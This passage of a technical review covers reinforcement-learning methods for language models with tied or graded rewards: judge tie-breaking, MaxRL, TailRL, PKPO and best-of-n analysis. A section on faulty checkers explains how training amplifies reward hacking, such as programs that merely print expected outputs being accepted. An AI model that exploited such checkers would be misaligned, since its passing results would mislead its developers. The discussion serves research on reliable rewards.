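| GPT-4o | Expected, rounded | 16% | 3% | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | Expected | – | – | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Most likely | 35% | 24% | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Expected, rounded | 26% | 7% | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Expected | – | – | 79.3 | 79.3 |

The paper gives no tie rate for unrounded expected scores, but exact ties should be very rare because these scores can take almost any value.

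Many answers that tied on their most likely grade still differed in quality. When GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on the 9-point scale, the expected score chose the better answer 72 per cent of the time, 22 points better than a coin toss. These ties made up 17 per cent of the pairs, so the gain adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy, which explains nearly all of the improvement from 84.0 to 88.0. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

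Expected scores help less if the judge explains its reasoning before grading, because the judge then puts most of its probability on one grade. Explaining first reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with expected scores from 79.3 to 72.7 per cent. Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

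In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's separate grades for two answers conflicted with its choice when it compared them directly. Using expected scores on a finer scale reduced the conflict rate from 23.3 to 14.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0 to 22.6 per cent for GPT-4o. But the measure counts equal grades as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so some of the improvement comes from having fewer ties.

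Neither paper used expected scores as rewards in GRPO. The closest test is in *TrustJudge*, which used them to choose preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs. Replacing ordinary 5-point grades with expected scores on a 100-point scale raised length-adjusted win rates from 19.1 to 20.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8 to 18.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains are small, and some of the improvement may come from the finer scale rather than from the use of expected scores.

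With GRPO, expected scores would also turn many exact ties, which produce no update, into near ties, which GRPO amplifies when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The 72 per cent accuracy on tied pairs may not hold within a group, because RewardBench pairs a good answer with a clearly worse one, while the answers in a group come from the same model and are often alike. Expected scores therefore seem safer without this division, or with a minimum value set for the standard deviation.

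### Comparing pairs only when every score is equal

*ConRub-Med* adds pairwise judge comparisons only when a group would otherwise produce no update. If all eight final rewards are exactly equal, it randomly splits the answers into four pairs. The judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get zero. Groups with unequal rewards keep their usual GRPO advantages.

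The rule rarely had any effect. During training, 847 groups tied, which gave about 3,400 pairs to compare. The judge preferred the same answer in both orders for only 120 of those pairs. As a result, 90 groups gained a signal, which is 11 per cent of the tied groups and about 0.6 per cent of all groups. Most of the tied groups already had full marks, and many of their answers may have been equally good, but the judge could have missed some real differences when its preference changed with the order.

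The table compares the untrained model with two training runs that differ only in this rule.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained without the rule | Trained with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six medical tests, average | 46.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| HealthBench-Hard, one of the six | 6.3 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| Three general tests, average | 70.6 | 63.0 | 74.3 |
| IFEval, one of the three | 87.3 | 44.4 | 74.7 |

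The medical average barely changed. The general average rose by 11.3 points, but 10.1 of those points came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Training without the rule had halved the model's IFEval score. Training with the rule avoided most of that loss, but the score was still below the untrained model's.

Ninety groups out of about 15,500 seem too few to make a 30-point difference on one test. IFEval scores also varied widely between the other runs, from 45 with one set of rubrics to 81–83 with three others. Zhu, Xia and colleagues used one training seed, so the 30-point difference may be mostly chance.

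How training uses the preferences could also matter. In another run, which added the same kind of preferences to GRPO through a separate DPO loss, the medical average fell to 43.0, below the untrained model's. The rule for equal scores takes little compute and does little harm when the judge is undecided, but its measured benefit is small.

Their scoring method distinguishes omissions from errors, which binary verdicts both mark as "unmet". The judge gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, and the reward is the average minus any penalty for excessive length. With the same rubrics, this raised the medical average from 49.3 to 51.5, a larger gain than the pairwise rule produced. The method also creates new ties. An answer with two correct points and one error now scores the same as an answer with one correct point and two omissions, though binary scoring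 would rank the first higher. Whether they should tie depends on how harmful the error is.

### Whether finer scales are better

On RewardBench, whether a scale with more grades reduced ties depended on how the program read the judge's grades. When it used the most likely grade, moving from 9 to 99 points gave GPT-4o slightly more ties and lower accuracy, because the model kept choosing multiples of five. When it used rounded expected scores, the finer scale removed most ties and improved accuracy for both judges. The finer scale did not help with unrounded expected scores, which already had almost no ties. Part of GPT-4o's worse performance on the finer scale may be due to OpenAI's interface, which reported probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens and left out about 12 per cent of the total probability.

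*TrustJudge* reports a clearer benefit from finer scales. Conflicts between grades and direct comparisons became less frequent as the scale went from 5 to 10 to 100 points, both for ordinary grades and for expected scores. Its starting scale was coarser, so there were probably more ties to remove.

Garg and colleagues compared two rating scales for training their model that judges pairs of answers, and found that the coarser scale worked better. They used their clipped baseline with both. The figures are percentages, and "other domain" means a subject the model had not trained on.

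| Ratings | Training domain, average accuracy | Training domain, at least one success in 16 | Other domain, average accuracy | Other domain, at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2 | 56 | 83 | 53 | 82 |
| 0 to 10 | 37 | 85 | 50 | 82 |

The paper suggests that the finer scale weakened the training signal by giving small amounts of partial credit. However, the scales differed in more than length. The four-point scale has no neutral rating, so every rating commits the model to "correct" or "incorrect", and the prompt explains what each number means. The paper doesn't say how the program converted rating differences on the longer scale into rewards, so the two runs may have rewarded the same mistake differently.

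The accuracy of 37 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from choosing between two answers at random, so the model may often have given equal ratings or failed to produce usable ones. It still succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 85 per cent of the questions, slightly more often than with the coarser scale, which suggests inconsistency more than a lack of ability.

The ratings in this experiment were the trained model's own output, and the program calculated the reward using the known correct answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn a task more easily when it has fewer possible ratings to choose from, but not how finely a separate judge should grade another model's answers.

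### Judge noise in rubric training

Breaking ties is useful only if the resulting order reflects quality rather than random variation in the judge's verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues measured this variation by having GPT-5.5 judge the same answers on the same criteria three times. Any two verdicts agreed 95 per cent of the time on average, and 89 per cent of the time on criteria that the model being judged sometimes met and sometimes missed.

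The ranking of answers was much less stable than the individual verdicts. The table's middle columns show how many pairs of answers with different scores kept their order when the judge graded them again. In this test, the item-response parameters came from fitting each rubric to 48 answers instead of from the rubric's text.

| Prompts | Tied pairs, points | Tied pairs, item response | Order kept, points | Order kept, item response | Separated and stable, points | Separated and stable, item response |
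|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.5% | 1.7% | 77.5% | 82.2% | 75.6% | 80.8% |
| Science | 13.3% | 12.5% | 70.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| RaR Science | 60.2% | 46.8% | 63.8% | 65.2% | 25.4% | 34.7% |

Comparing two answers on ten criteria takes 20 verdicts, so at an agreement rate of 95 per cent, one verdict will change on average if the judge repeats its work. Most criteria don't separate the answers in a group, so one changed verdict can easily reverse the order of two answers or make them tie. On average over the three sets of prompts, about 29 per cent of the pairs with different point totals did not keep their order.

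On RaR Science, item-response scores reduced the tie rate by 13.4 percentage points and increased the share of pairs with a stable order by 9.3 points. The newly separated pairs were therefore about as stable as the others. A stable order isn't necessarily correct, though, since ranking tied answers alphabetically would also be stable but would teach the model nothing useful.

The type of error also affects which reward is better. Yazdani and colleagues added artificial errors to the verdicts and measured how close the resulting advantages stayed to the original ones. When the errors fell on a random 30 per cent of the criteria, item-response scores stayed closer than the plain share of criteria met, by 5.1 points of cosine similarity. Item-response scores did worse than the plain share by 0.8 points when the errors affected all criteria equally, and by 1.2 points when the judge was too lenient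 towards longer answers. Reweighting the criteria can reduce the influence of unreliable ones, but it can't correct a bias that affects every criterion in the same direction.

Judging each criterion several times and averaging the verdicts would reduce random noise and produce fewer ties, because the average can take values between 0 and 1. It would also take longer, and judging was already the longest stage of every training step that Yazdani and colleagues timed. Their method can offset some of the added time by judging only the criteria it expects to be most informative about the current answers. Using half the criteria, it trained Qwen3.5-4B to within 0.1 points of the model's score under ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. They did not test whether using the saved requests for repeated verdicts would improve training.

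## Rare high rewards above a common middling one

A safe answer with a middling reward can keep a model from finding better ones. The clearest example is the C++ experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, in which copying the input earned a reward of 1 and only 2.1 per cent of the untrained model's rewrites earned more. They trained the model with GRPO, RLOO and their own method, Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL). They ran each method three times, each for one pass through the data, with 16 rollouts per program.

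With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy its input. More than 98 per cent of its programs were correct, but the mean reward settled just below 1. TailRL produced fewer correct programs but a mean reward of 2.92. The gap widened when the team sampled 1,024 rewrites of each test program and kept the fastest correct one. The average speed-up was 7.7 times for TailRL, 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO. The untrained model's best rewrites approached a speed-up of 2, so training with GRPO or RLOO made the model worse by this measure.

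Simple changes can produce a high speed-up. For a program that computes the edit distance between two strings, TailRL's best of 64 rewrites ran 27 times faster but used the same algorithm. It skipped clearing a table of a million entries and replaced C++ input and output functions with C ones. The untrained model's best rewrite also skipped clearing the table and ran five times faster.

### Why the model learned to copy

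Copying earns a reward of 1, while the same model reached a mean reward of 2.92 in the same number of steps. GRPO and RLOO therefore failed to find a policy with a much higher mean reward, even though RLOO directly estimates how to raise it.

A simplified prompt shows how this can happen. Suppose 74.4 per cent of answers are wrong and score 0, 23.5 per cent are copies and score 1, and 2.1 per cent are faster programs and score 3. The mean reward is about 0.30, so a copy has an advantage of +0.70 and a faster program +2.70. But copies are 11 times as common, so multiplying each advantage by its probability gives 0.165 for copying and 0.057 for faster programs. Copying therefore gains more at first.

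As copying spreads, the mean reward approaches 1 and faster programs become harder to sample. If their probability falls to 0.1 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 contain one. An exact gradient would still increase their probability, but very weakly. When every answer in a group is a copy, every advantage is zero, whatever the reward for a copy.

A developer could also remove this trap by changing the reward, for example by giving unchanged programs a reward of 0. All the runs used the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether TailRL would still have an advantage after that change.

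### Maximising the logarithm of the pass rate

TailRL extends MaxRL, a method for pass-or-fail rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents MaxRL, which is designed to maximise log p instead of the pass rate p. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so an improvement from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as one from 50 to 100 per cent.

This gradient is easy to estimate, because ∇p/p is also the average of ∇ log π over correct answers. MaxRL averages ∇ log π over the correct answers in a group and subtracts the average over the whole group to reduce noise. This amounts to dividing by the group mean instead of the standard deviation:

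Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / μ

If one of eight answers is correct, MaxRL gives it an advantage of +7 and each wrong answer −1. If seven are correct, each gets +0.14 and the wrong one gets −1. If none is correct, MaxRL makes no update.

The logarithm has a series expansion that links it to repeated sampling:

log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ / k, so ∇ log p = Σ (1/k) · ∇pass@k

where both sums run over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A group of G answers can't supply the whole series. In the form above, MaxRL's average update contains exactly the first G − 1 terms, which means that an improvement in p has a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))/p. Larger groups therefore change the objective as well as reducing noise.

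| Pass rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, groups of 8 | MaxRL, groups of 8 | MaxRL, groups of 128 | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 72 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

MaxRL favours hard prompts more strongly than GRPO's arcsine objective does, and it gives no extra weight to easy ones.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, using 16 rollouts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-answer accuracy on four benchmarks. It also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to get the same result.

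MaxRL can be slower at first. When the team trained a 360-million-parameter model on grade-school maths for 50 passes through the data, GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL took about 30 passes to overtake them, but it finished with higher accuracy and lost much less pass@k. A developer with a small training budget might have stopped before seeing any benefit.

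### From one threshold to all of them

MaxRL needs a definition of success, and a graded reward offers many. For the C++ task, success could mean a correct program, one that runs twice as fast or one that runs ten times as fast. TailRL uses every possible threshold. Write p(τ) for the probability that an answer's reward exceeds τ, and R for the highest possible reward. If rewards are never negative, then

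mean reward = ∫₀ᴿ p(τ) dτ, TailRL's objective = ∫₀ᴿ log p(τ) dτ

(leaving out a constant factor of 1/R). If the reward is pass-or-fail, p(τ) is the same for every threshold below 1, and TailRL reduces to MaxRL. On the C++ task, copying gives p(τ) = 0 at every threshold above 1, so the logarithm there is minus infinity. With finite groups the penalty is finite but still large.

The link to repeated sampling also carries over. Call the expected highest reward among k answers best-of-k. The highest reward fails to exceed τ only if all k answers fail to, so

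best-of-k = ∫₀ᴿ [1 − (1 − p(τ))ᵏ] dτ

Applying the series for log p at each threshold gives a gradient of Σ (1/k) · ∇best-of-k. The first term is the gradient of the mean reward, and later terms increasingly emphasise the upper tail.

To estimate this from a group, TailRL takes each threshold in turn and divides one unit of credit equally among the answers that exceed it. An answer's weight is its total credit over all thresholds. After sorting the rewards from lowest to highest, the program can compute the weights in one pass:

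ω₍ᵢ₎ = ω₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + (r₍ᵢ₎ − r₍ᵢ₋₁₎) / (G − i + 1)

starting from a reward and a weight of zero. In the example group, three answers exceed every threshold between 0 and 1, so each gets 1/3. Only the best answer exceeds the thresholds between 1 and 3, so it gets another 2, for a total of 7/3. TailRL then subtracts the mean weight, 0.375.

| Reward | Rollouts | Reward minus mean | TailRL weight | TailRL weight minus mean |
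|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.375 | 1/3 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | +2.375 | 7/3 | +1.96 |

An answer that scores 1 now gets a slight push down instead of a push up, and the best answer gets all of the upward push. If the best answer scored M instead of 3, TailRL would push the middling answers down whenever M exceeded 8/3, while subtracting the mean would do so only when M exceeded 6. The columns are on different scales because TailRL adds up the answers' contributions and the other methods average them, so a program that averages should multiply TailRL's weights by eight.

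*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TailRL as imitation of the model's own better answers. In the example group, the model would imitate one of the answers whose reward exceeds a random threshold between 0 and 3. It would imitate the best answer with probability 7/9 and each middling answer with probability 1/9. These probabilities are the TailRL weights divided by 3.

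On the simplified C++ prompt, TailRL with groups of 16 gives a total push of 0.59 to faster programs and 0.55 to copies. Copying still gains probability at the start, but it no longer crowds out the faster programs.

TailRL can also lower the mean reward. Suppose copying earns 1, while trying to write a faster program earns 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise, and training can change only how often the model tries. An attempt earns 0.6 on average, so always copying gives the highest mean reward. With very large groups, TailRL's objective is highest when the model copies one time in six, which gives a mean reward of 0.67. The model in the C++ experiment did better because it could learn to make its attempts succeed more often.

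Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving thresholds unequal weights is equivalent to stretching the reward scale, so the choice of scale also affects how much different thresholds count. If the reward is the speed-up itself, an improvement from 4x to 8x covers four times as wide a range of thresholds as one from 1x to 2x, whereas the two ranges are equal if the reward is the logarithm of the speed-up. A developer who cares about proportional gains might prefer the logarithm, but would then have to assign incorrect programs a separate finite score.

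### Mazes, screen clicks and bounding boxes

In the maze experiment, a model with 3 million parameters wrote paths through 17-by-17-cell mazes. It earned partial reward for getting closer to the goal and full reward only for a shortest path. Ramasubramanian and colleagues started from seven versions of the model, whose rates of finding a shortest path ranged from 0.012 to 0.83 per cent, and trained each with 16 rollouts per maze.

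When training started from the weakest models, which rarely found a shortest path, TailRL learned to solve the mazes, while GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably. When it started from the strongest models, all three methods learned well and had similar single-attempt results, although TailRL still gained more from extra attempts.

TailRL also needs enough samples to find the rare rewards. When the model started out finding a shortest path in 0.024 per cent of rollouts, TailRL failed with four rollouts per maze but learned with 16. Each training step used 256 mazes, so at first the model would have found a shortest path about once every four steps with four rollouts per maze, and about once per step with 16. GRPO and RLOO gained little from more rollouts, even at 256 per maze.

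The screen-clicking experiment used vision models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Given a screenshot and an instruction, the model output the coordinates of a click. The reward combined closeness to the target, a bonus for hitting it and a smaller bonus for the right format. With one attempt, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test based on professional software. With more attempts, RLOO's success rate levelled off much sooner. TailRL matched RLOO's success rate at 1,024 attempts with eight attempts on the smaller model and four on the larger.

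With 128 attempts, TailRL beat the better of GRPO and RLOO in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and software category, by up to 12 percentage points, and statistically tied in the other. Each method had only one training run per model size, so the reported uncertainty covers the choice of test questions but not differences between runs. Extra attempts help only if something can identify the successful one. A person who asks for a single click would notice little difference between TailRL and RLOO.

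TailRL did give better single answers on the task of drawing a box around an object in a photograph. The reward was the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. TailRL with 16 rollouts beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024 rollouts. The gap in average overlap was about 0.09 on easy images and 0.18 on hard ones, where the object was very small or almost filled the frame.

This task also shows the drawback of turning a graded reward into pass or fail. MaxRL, trained with an overlap of 0.5 as the pass mark, and TailRL, trained on the full reward, both produced boxes with an overlap above 0.5 for about 78 per cent of images. MaxRL's overlap exceeded 0.9 for 2 per cent of images, compared with 39 per cent for TailRL. Raising MaxRL's pass mark to 0.75 increased its share above 0.9 to only 24 per cent.

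### Aiming at one number of samples

If a developer knows how many attempts (k) the model will get, training can target that number directly. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (PKPO), Walder and Karkhanis (2025) derived a way to do this for any k up to the group size. PKPO maximises pass@k for pass-or-fail rewards and best-of-k for graded ones.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p. As Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out, this is k times the ordinary gradient, multiplied by the probability that the other k − 1 answers all fail. With k = 8, the ordinary gradient gets a weight of 5.6 at a pass rate of 5 per cent but only 0.06 at 50 per cent. Training therefore almost stops on a prompt once the model solves it half the time. MaxRL's weight never falls below 1, because it includes the ordinary gradient for a single answer.

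The table compares ordinary training (k = 1) with PKPO at k = 8. Walder and Karkhanis used 16 rollouts per prompt and three runs per setting. The last two rows show results on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract grid puzzles. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Model | One answer, k = 1 → k = 8 | Best of 16, k = 1 → k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Gemma 2 9B | 22.2 → 20.7 | 42.6 → 48.4 |
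| Maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2 → 48.6 | 56.8 → 61.9 |
| Coding | Gemma 2 9B | 37.7 → 35.8 | 61.0 → 71.9 |
| Coding | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 → 63.6 | 72.8 → 79.3 |
| Puzzles | Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 → 26.7 | 8.2 → 44.5 |
| Puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 → 29.7 | 8.0 → 43.1 |

On maths and coding, PKPO lost 1.5 to 3.8 points of single-answer accuracy but gained more than that with 16 answers. On the puzzles, where ordinary training stalled, it improved both measures by a wide margin. As with TailRL in the C++ experiment, rewarding the best of several answers also improved single answers. The trade-off on maths and coding may be avoidable. In another run, Walder and Karkhanis used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 after that. The final model matched ordinary training on single answers and did better with several.

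PKPO's estimates become noisier as k approaches the group size. An earlier method with the same aim, run with k equal to the group size, solved 22 and 36 per cent of the training puzzles at least once, while PKPO with k = 8 solved 84 and 89 per cent.

The baseline that Walder and Karkhanis used in their language-model runs also never gives an answer negative credit, because the credit is the amount by which the answer raises the highest reward in a subset of the group. With k = 8, the best answer in the example group gets +2 and the other seven get 0. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantages average zero, to make training more stable.

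Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with PKPO on two tasks. On bounding boxes, the two methods tied on the best of 1,024 samples, but TailRL had a much higher average overlap. On mazes, PKPO improved from every starting point but still scored lower than TailRL on a single attempt. TailRL seems the better default when the number of samples is unknown or one answer has to suffice. They did not compare the two on the C++ task, where the trap was most obvious.

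### When the rare high reward is a mistake

A method that amplifies rare high rewards also amplifies rare scoring errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, notes that even GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. The amount of harm depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b. The measured pass rate is

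q = a + (1 − a − b) · p

and its gradient is (1 − a − b) · ∇p. As long as a + b is below 1, the average update still points towards correct answers. But MaxRL now divides by q instead of p, and q can't fall below a when a + b is below 1. If p is 0.1 per cent and a is 5 per cent, the weight on that prompt falls from about 1,000 to about 20, even with unlimited samples. Random acceptances therefore cancel much of the emphasis on hard prompts but don't teach the model a particular mistake.

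If a test suite has a systematic error, such as always accepting programs that merely print the expected outputs, training makes those programs more common. MaxRL gives a prompt with this error more influence while those programs are rare. Suppose the checker accepts 1 per cent of the answers to one prompt, and all the accepted answers are wrong. Compared with a prompt that has a pass rate of one half, the first prompt gets 1.4 times the weight under GRPO with groups of eight, 3.4 times under MaxRL with groups of eight, and 36 times under MaxRL with groups of 128.

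TailRL has another weakness when repeated measurements of the same answer vary. In the example group, an answer that always scores 1 gets an advantage of −0.04. Suppose instead that one of those answers scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Its average reward is still 1, but its average TailRL advantage rises to +0.04. The gain from a high score outweighs the loss from a low one because fewer answers share the credit at higher thresholds. Subtracting the group mean gives an average advantage of +0.375 in both cases. TailRL could therefore teach a model to write programs with erratic running times. Ramasubramanian and colleagues avoided this problem by timing programs on a simulated processor, which always gives the same result for the same program and input. They assume deterministic rewards throughout, so their results don't show how noise affects TailRL.

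Tests of noisy rewards in ordinary training have had mixed results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems with artificial errors in the rewards. The average validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the error-free run at error rates up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent. They caution that their confidence intervals allow for larger losses, and that an overall error rate doesn't fully describe the effect on learning.

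*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the broader claim that this kind of training tolerates noise. It argues that one earlier result relied on a supposedly noisy dataset that contained many correct labels, and that another relied on random flips, whereas real checkers usually apply fixed rules. A fixed rule makes the same mistake on the same answer every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites arithmetic experiments in which systematic false acceptances could make training collapse while random ones did not. It also cites an audit of two collections of software-engineering tasks, in which 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks accepted a wrong patch.

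These results suggest that MaxRL, TailRL and PKPO can be unsafe to use even when the reward's error rate is low. Errors among the rare high scorers matter most, and a small random sample of answers would contain few of them. A developer could instead rerun the highest-scoring answer in each group on additional tests before using its reward, which for groups of 16 means rechecking only one answer in 16. Capping the reward would also help with TailRL, because the weights in a group add up to the group's highest reward. If a faulty timer gave the best answer in the example group a score of 100 instead of 3, that answer would get an advantage of about +87, and the other seven would all get between −12.5 and −12.2, almost regardless of their quality.

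## Choosing the best of n answers when scores are lumpy

Best-of-n sampling also lets a developer benefit from rare high scores without further training the model. When scores are lumpy, several answers often tie for first place. Two common formulas, one for the expected gain and one for how far selection changes the model's output, can then be badly wrong.

### The distribution of the selected score

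Write F(s) for the probability that one answer scores s or less, and F(s−) for the probability that it scores strictly less than s. The highest of n independent scores is at most s with probability F(s)ⁿ. Therefore

P(selected score = s) = F(s)ⁿ − F(s−)ⁿ

The two terms are equal when the score is continuous, so no single value has a positive probability. If the score is lumpy, F jumps at each value that has a point mass, and the formula gives that value's mass after selection. Suppose a model's answers score 0, 1 and 3 in the same proportions as in the example group.

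| n | Selected score 0 | Selected score 1 | Selected score 3 | Average selected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 43.4% | 41.4% | 1.68 |
| 16 | 0.05% | 11.8% | 88.2% | 2.76 |
| 64 | 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% | 3.00 |

As n grows, middling answers are chosen more often at first, because they beat the zeros, and then almost never. Once the sample nearly always contains a 3, the top score, drawing more answers can barely improve the result.

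The formula gives the probability of a score, not of a particular answer. If the program breaks ties at random, the selected answer is a random draw from all the answers with the winning score. An answer y with score s and original probability π(y) then has probability

π(y) · (F(s)ⁿ − F(s−)ⁿ) / (F(s) − F(s−))

Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of every answer with the same score by the same factor. Suppose half the correct answers to a problem are clearly explained and half are not. Selecting with a pass-or-fail check leaves that ratio unchanged, however many answers the program draws.

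*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) breaks ties by choosing the answer that the model generated first, which is equivalent to a random choice when the samples are independent. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead takes a majority vote over the tied answers, which adds information that the scores don't contain. A judge's expected grade could also break many ties.

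### Gains measured in standard deviations

For Gaussian scores, the expected gain from best-of-n is σ times a number that depends only on n, such as 1.77 for n = 16. For pass-or-fail scores with pass rate p, the gain in standard deviations is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

The last column below uses the three-valued distribution from the table above.

| n | Gaussian | Pass-or-fail, p = 0.5 | Pass-or-fail, p = 0.02 | Scores of 0, 1 and 3 |
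|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 2.16 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.00 | 5.04 | 2.39 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 6.96 | 2.39 |

A Gaussian forecast can err in either direction. At p = 0.5 and n = 16, it predicts an average selected score of 0.5 + 1.77 × 0.5 = 1.38, although no answer can score more than 1. At p = 0.02, it is too high at n = 4 and too low at n = 64, where it predicts 0.35 but the true figure is 0.73. It is nearly right at n = 16 only because the predicted and true curves cross near there. A forecast's accuracy at one value of n is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate at another.

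The gain from pass-or-fail selection is also at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, where p is the probability of passing. This limit is 1 at p = 0.5 and 7 at p = 0.02. A Gaussian forecast keeps growing with n, so it eventually becomes too high for any score with a maximum.

The forecast also needs the standard deviation within each prompt, because pooled scores can vary widely even when selection gains nothing on any prompt.

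### Forecasting from the upper tail alone

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* assumes only that the upper tail of the scores is Gaussian. Its method draws a small number of answers and keeps those scoring above a high quantile. It then finds the Gaussian whose upper tail has the same mean and variance as these top scores. If that Gaussian has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the predicted best score among N answers is μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

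If the assumption holds, the error is at most of the order of √(log N / m), plus a term that shrinks exponentially in N. Forecasting for 4,096 answers instead of 64 doubles log N, so the same guarantee takes about twice as many samples. The evidence for the assumption includes 5,000 scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a competition problem. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the highest scores followed a Gaussian curve closely.

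The method suits the nearly continuous scores of such reward models, but it can fail when the distribution has point masses. Suppose a developer applies it to pass-or-fail scores with a pass rate of p = 0.02 and tries to keep the top 10 per cent. The 90th percentile is 0, and every answer scores at least 0, so the "tail" contains the whole sample. The fit has a mean of about −0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.34, and it forecasts 0.22 for the best of 64 answers instead of 0.73. For pass-or-fail scores, a developer can estimate p and use 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ directly.

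The paper also uses its forecasts to divide a fixed number of samples among partial answers. The model writes several partial answers, completes each a few times, and uses the remaining samples to complete the one with the highest forecast. This gave higher rewards than ordinary best-of-n with the same number of samples. But those rewards were the reward model's scores, so the result doesn't show that the selected answers were better.

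### How far selection moves the policy

Researchers often compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning by how much reward each gains for a given KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, they usually calculate the divergence as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

When scores are continuous, the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the distribution of single answers is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Let u be the probability that a random answer scores below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over selected answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, so the divergence is log n + (n − 1)(−1/n), which equals the formula above.

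Many papers treated the formula as exact for language models too. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is only an upper bound. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

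Pass-or-fail scores with p = 0.5 and random tie-breaking give the same result, even if there are millions of different correct answers. With n = 16, selection makes each correct answer almost exactly twice as likely, so the divergence is 0.69. The formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84. For any lumpy score with random tie-breaking, the true divergence is

KL = Σ q(s) · log(q(s)/p(s))

where p(s) is the original probability of score s and q(s) its probability after selection. It can't exceed the logarithm of 1/p(s) for the highest score. For scores of 0, 1 and 3 in the proportions above, it is 1.63 at n = 16 and never exceeds log 8 ≈ 2.08.

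Beirami and colleagues also show that if every answer has a different reward and none has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when δ is very small. Most language-model outputs seem to have a very small δ, because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely. But pass-or-fail scores give many answers the same reward, so the bound doesn't apply. With p = 0.5 and n = 16, the formula is 1.14 too high, however rare the individual answers are.

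A proposed estimator improves on the old formula by using the original model's probability of the selected answer. But when there are many correct answers, each of them rare, its estimate is close to the old formula's. Using the probability of the selected answer's score instead would fix this, and gives 0.69 in the pass-or-fail example.

The upper bound still holds when scores tie. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves this with the data processing inequality, which states that processing two random quantities in the same way can't increase the divergence between their distributions. Coarsening u into a lumpy score loses information, so it can't increase the divergence.

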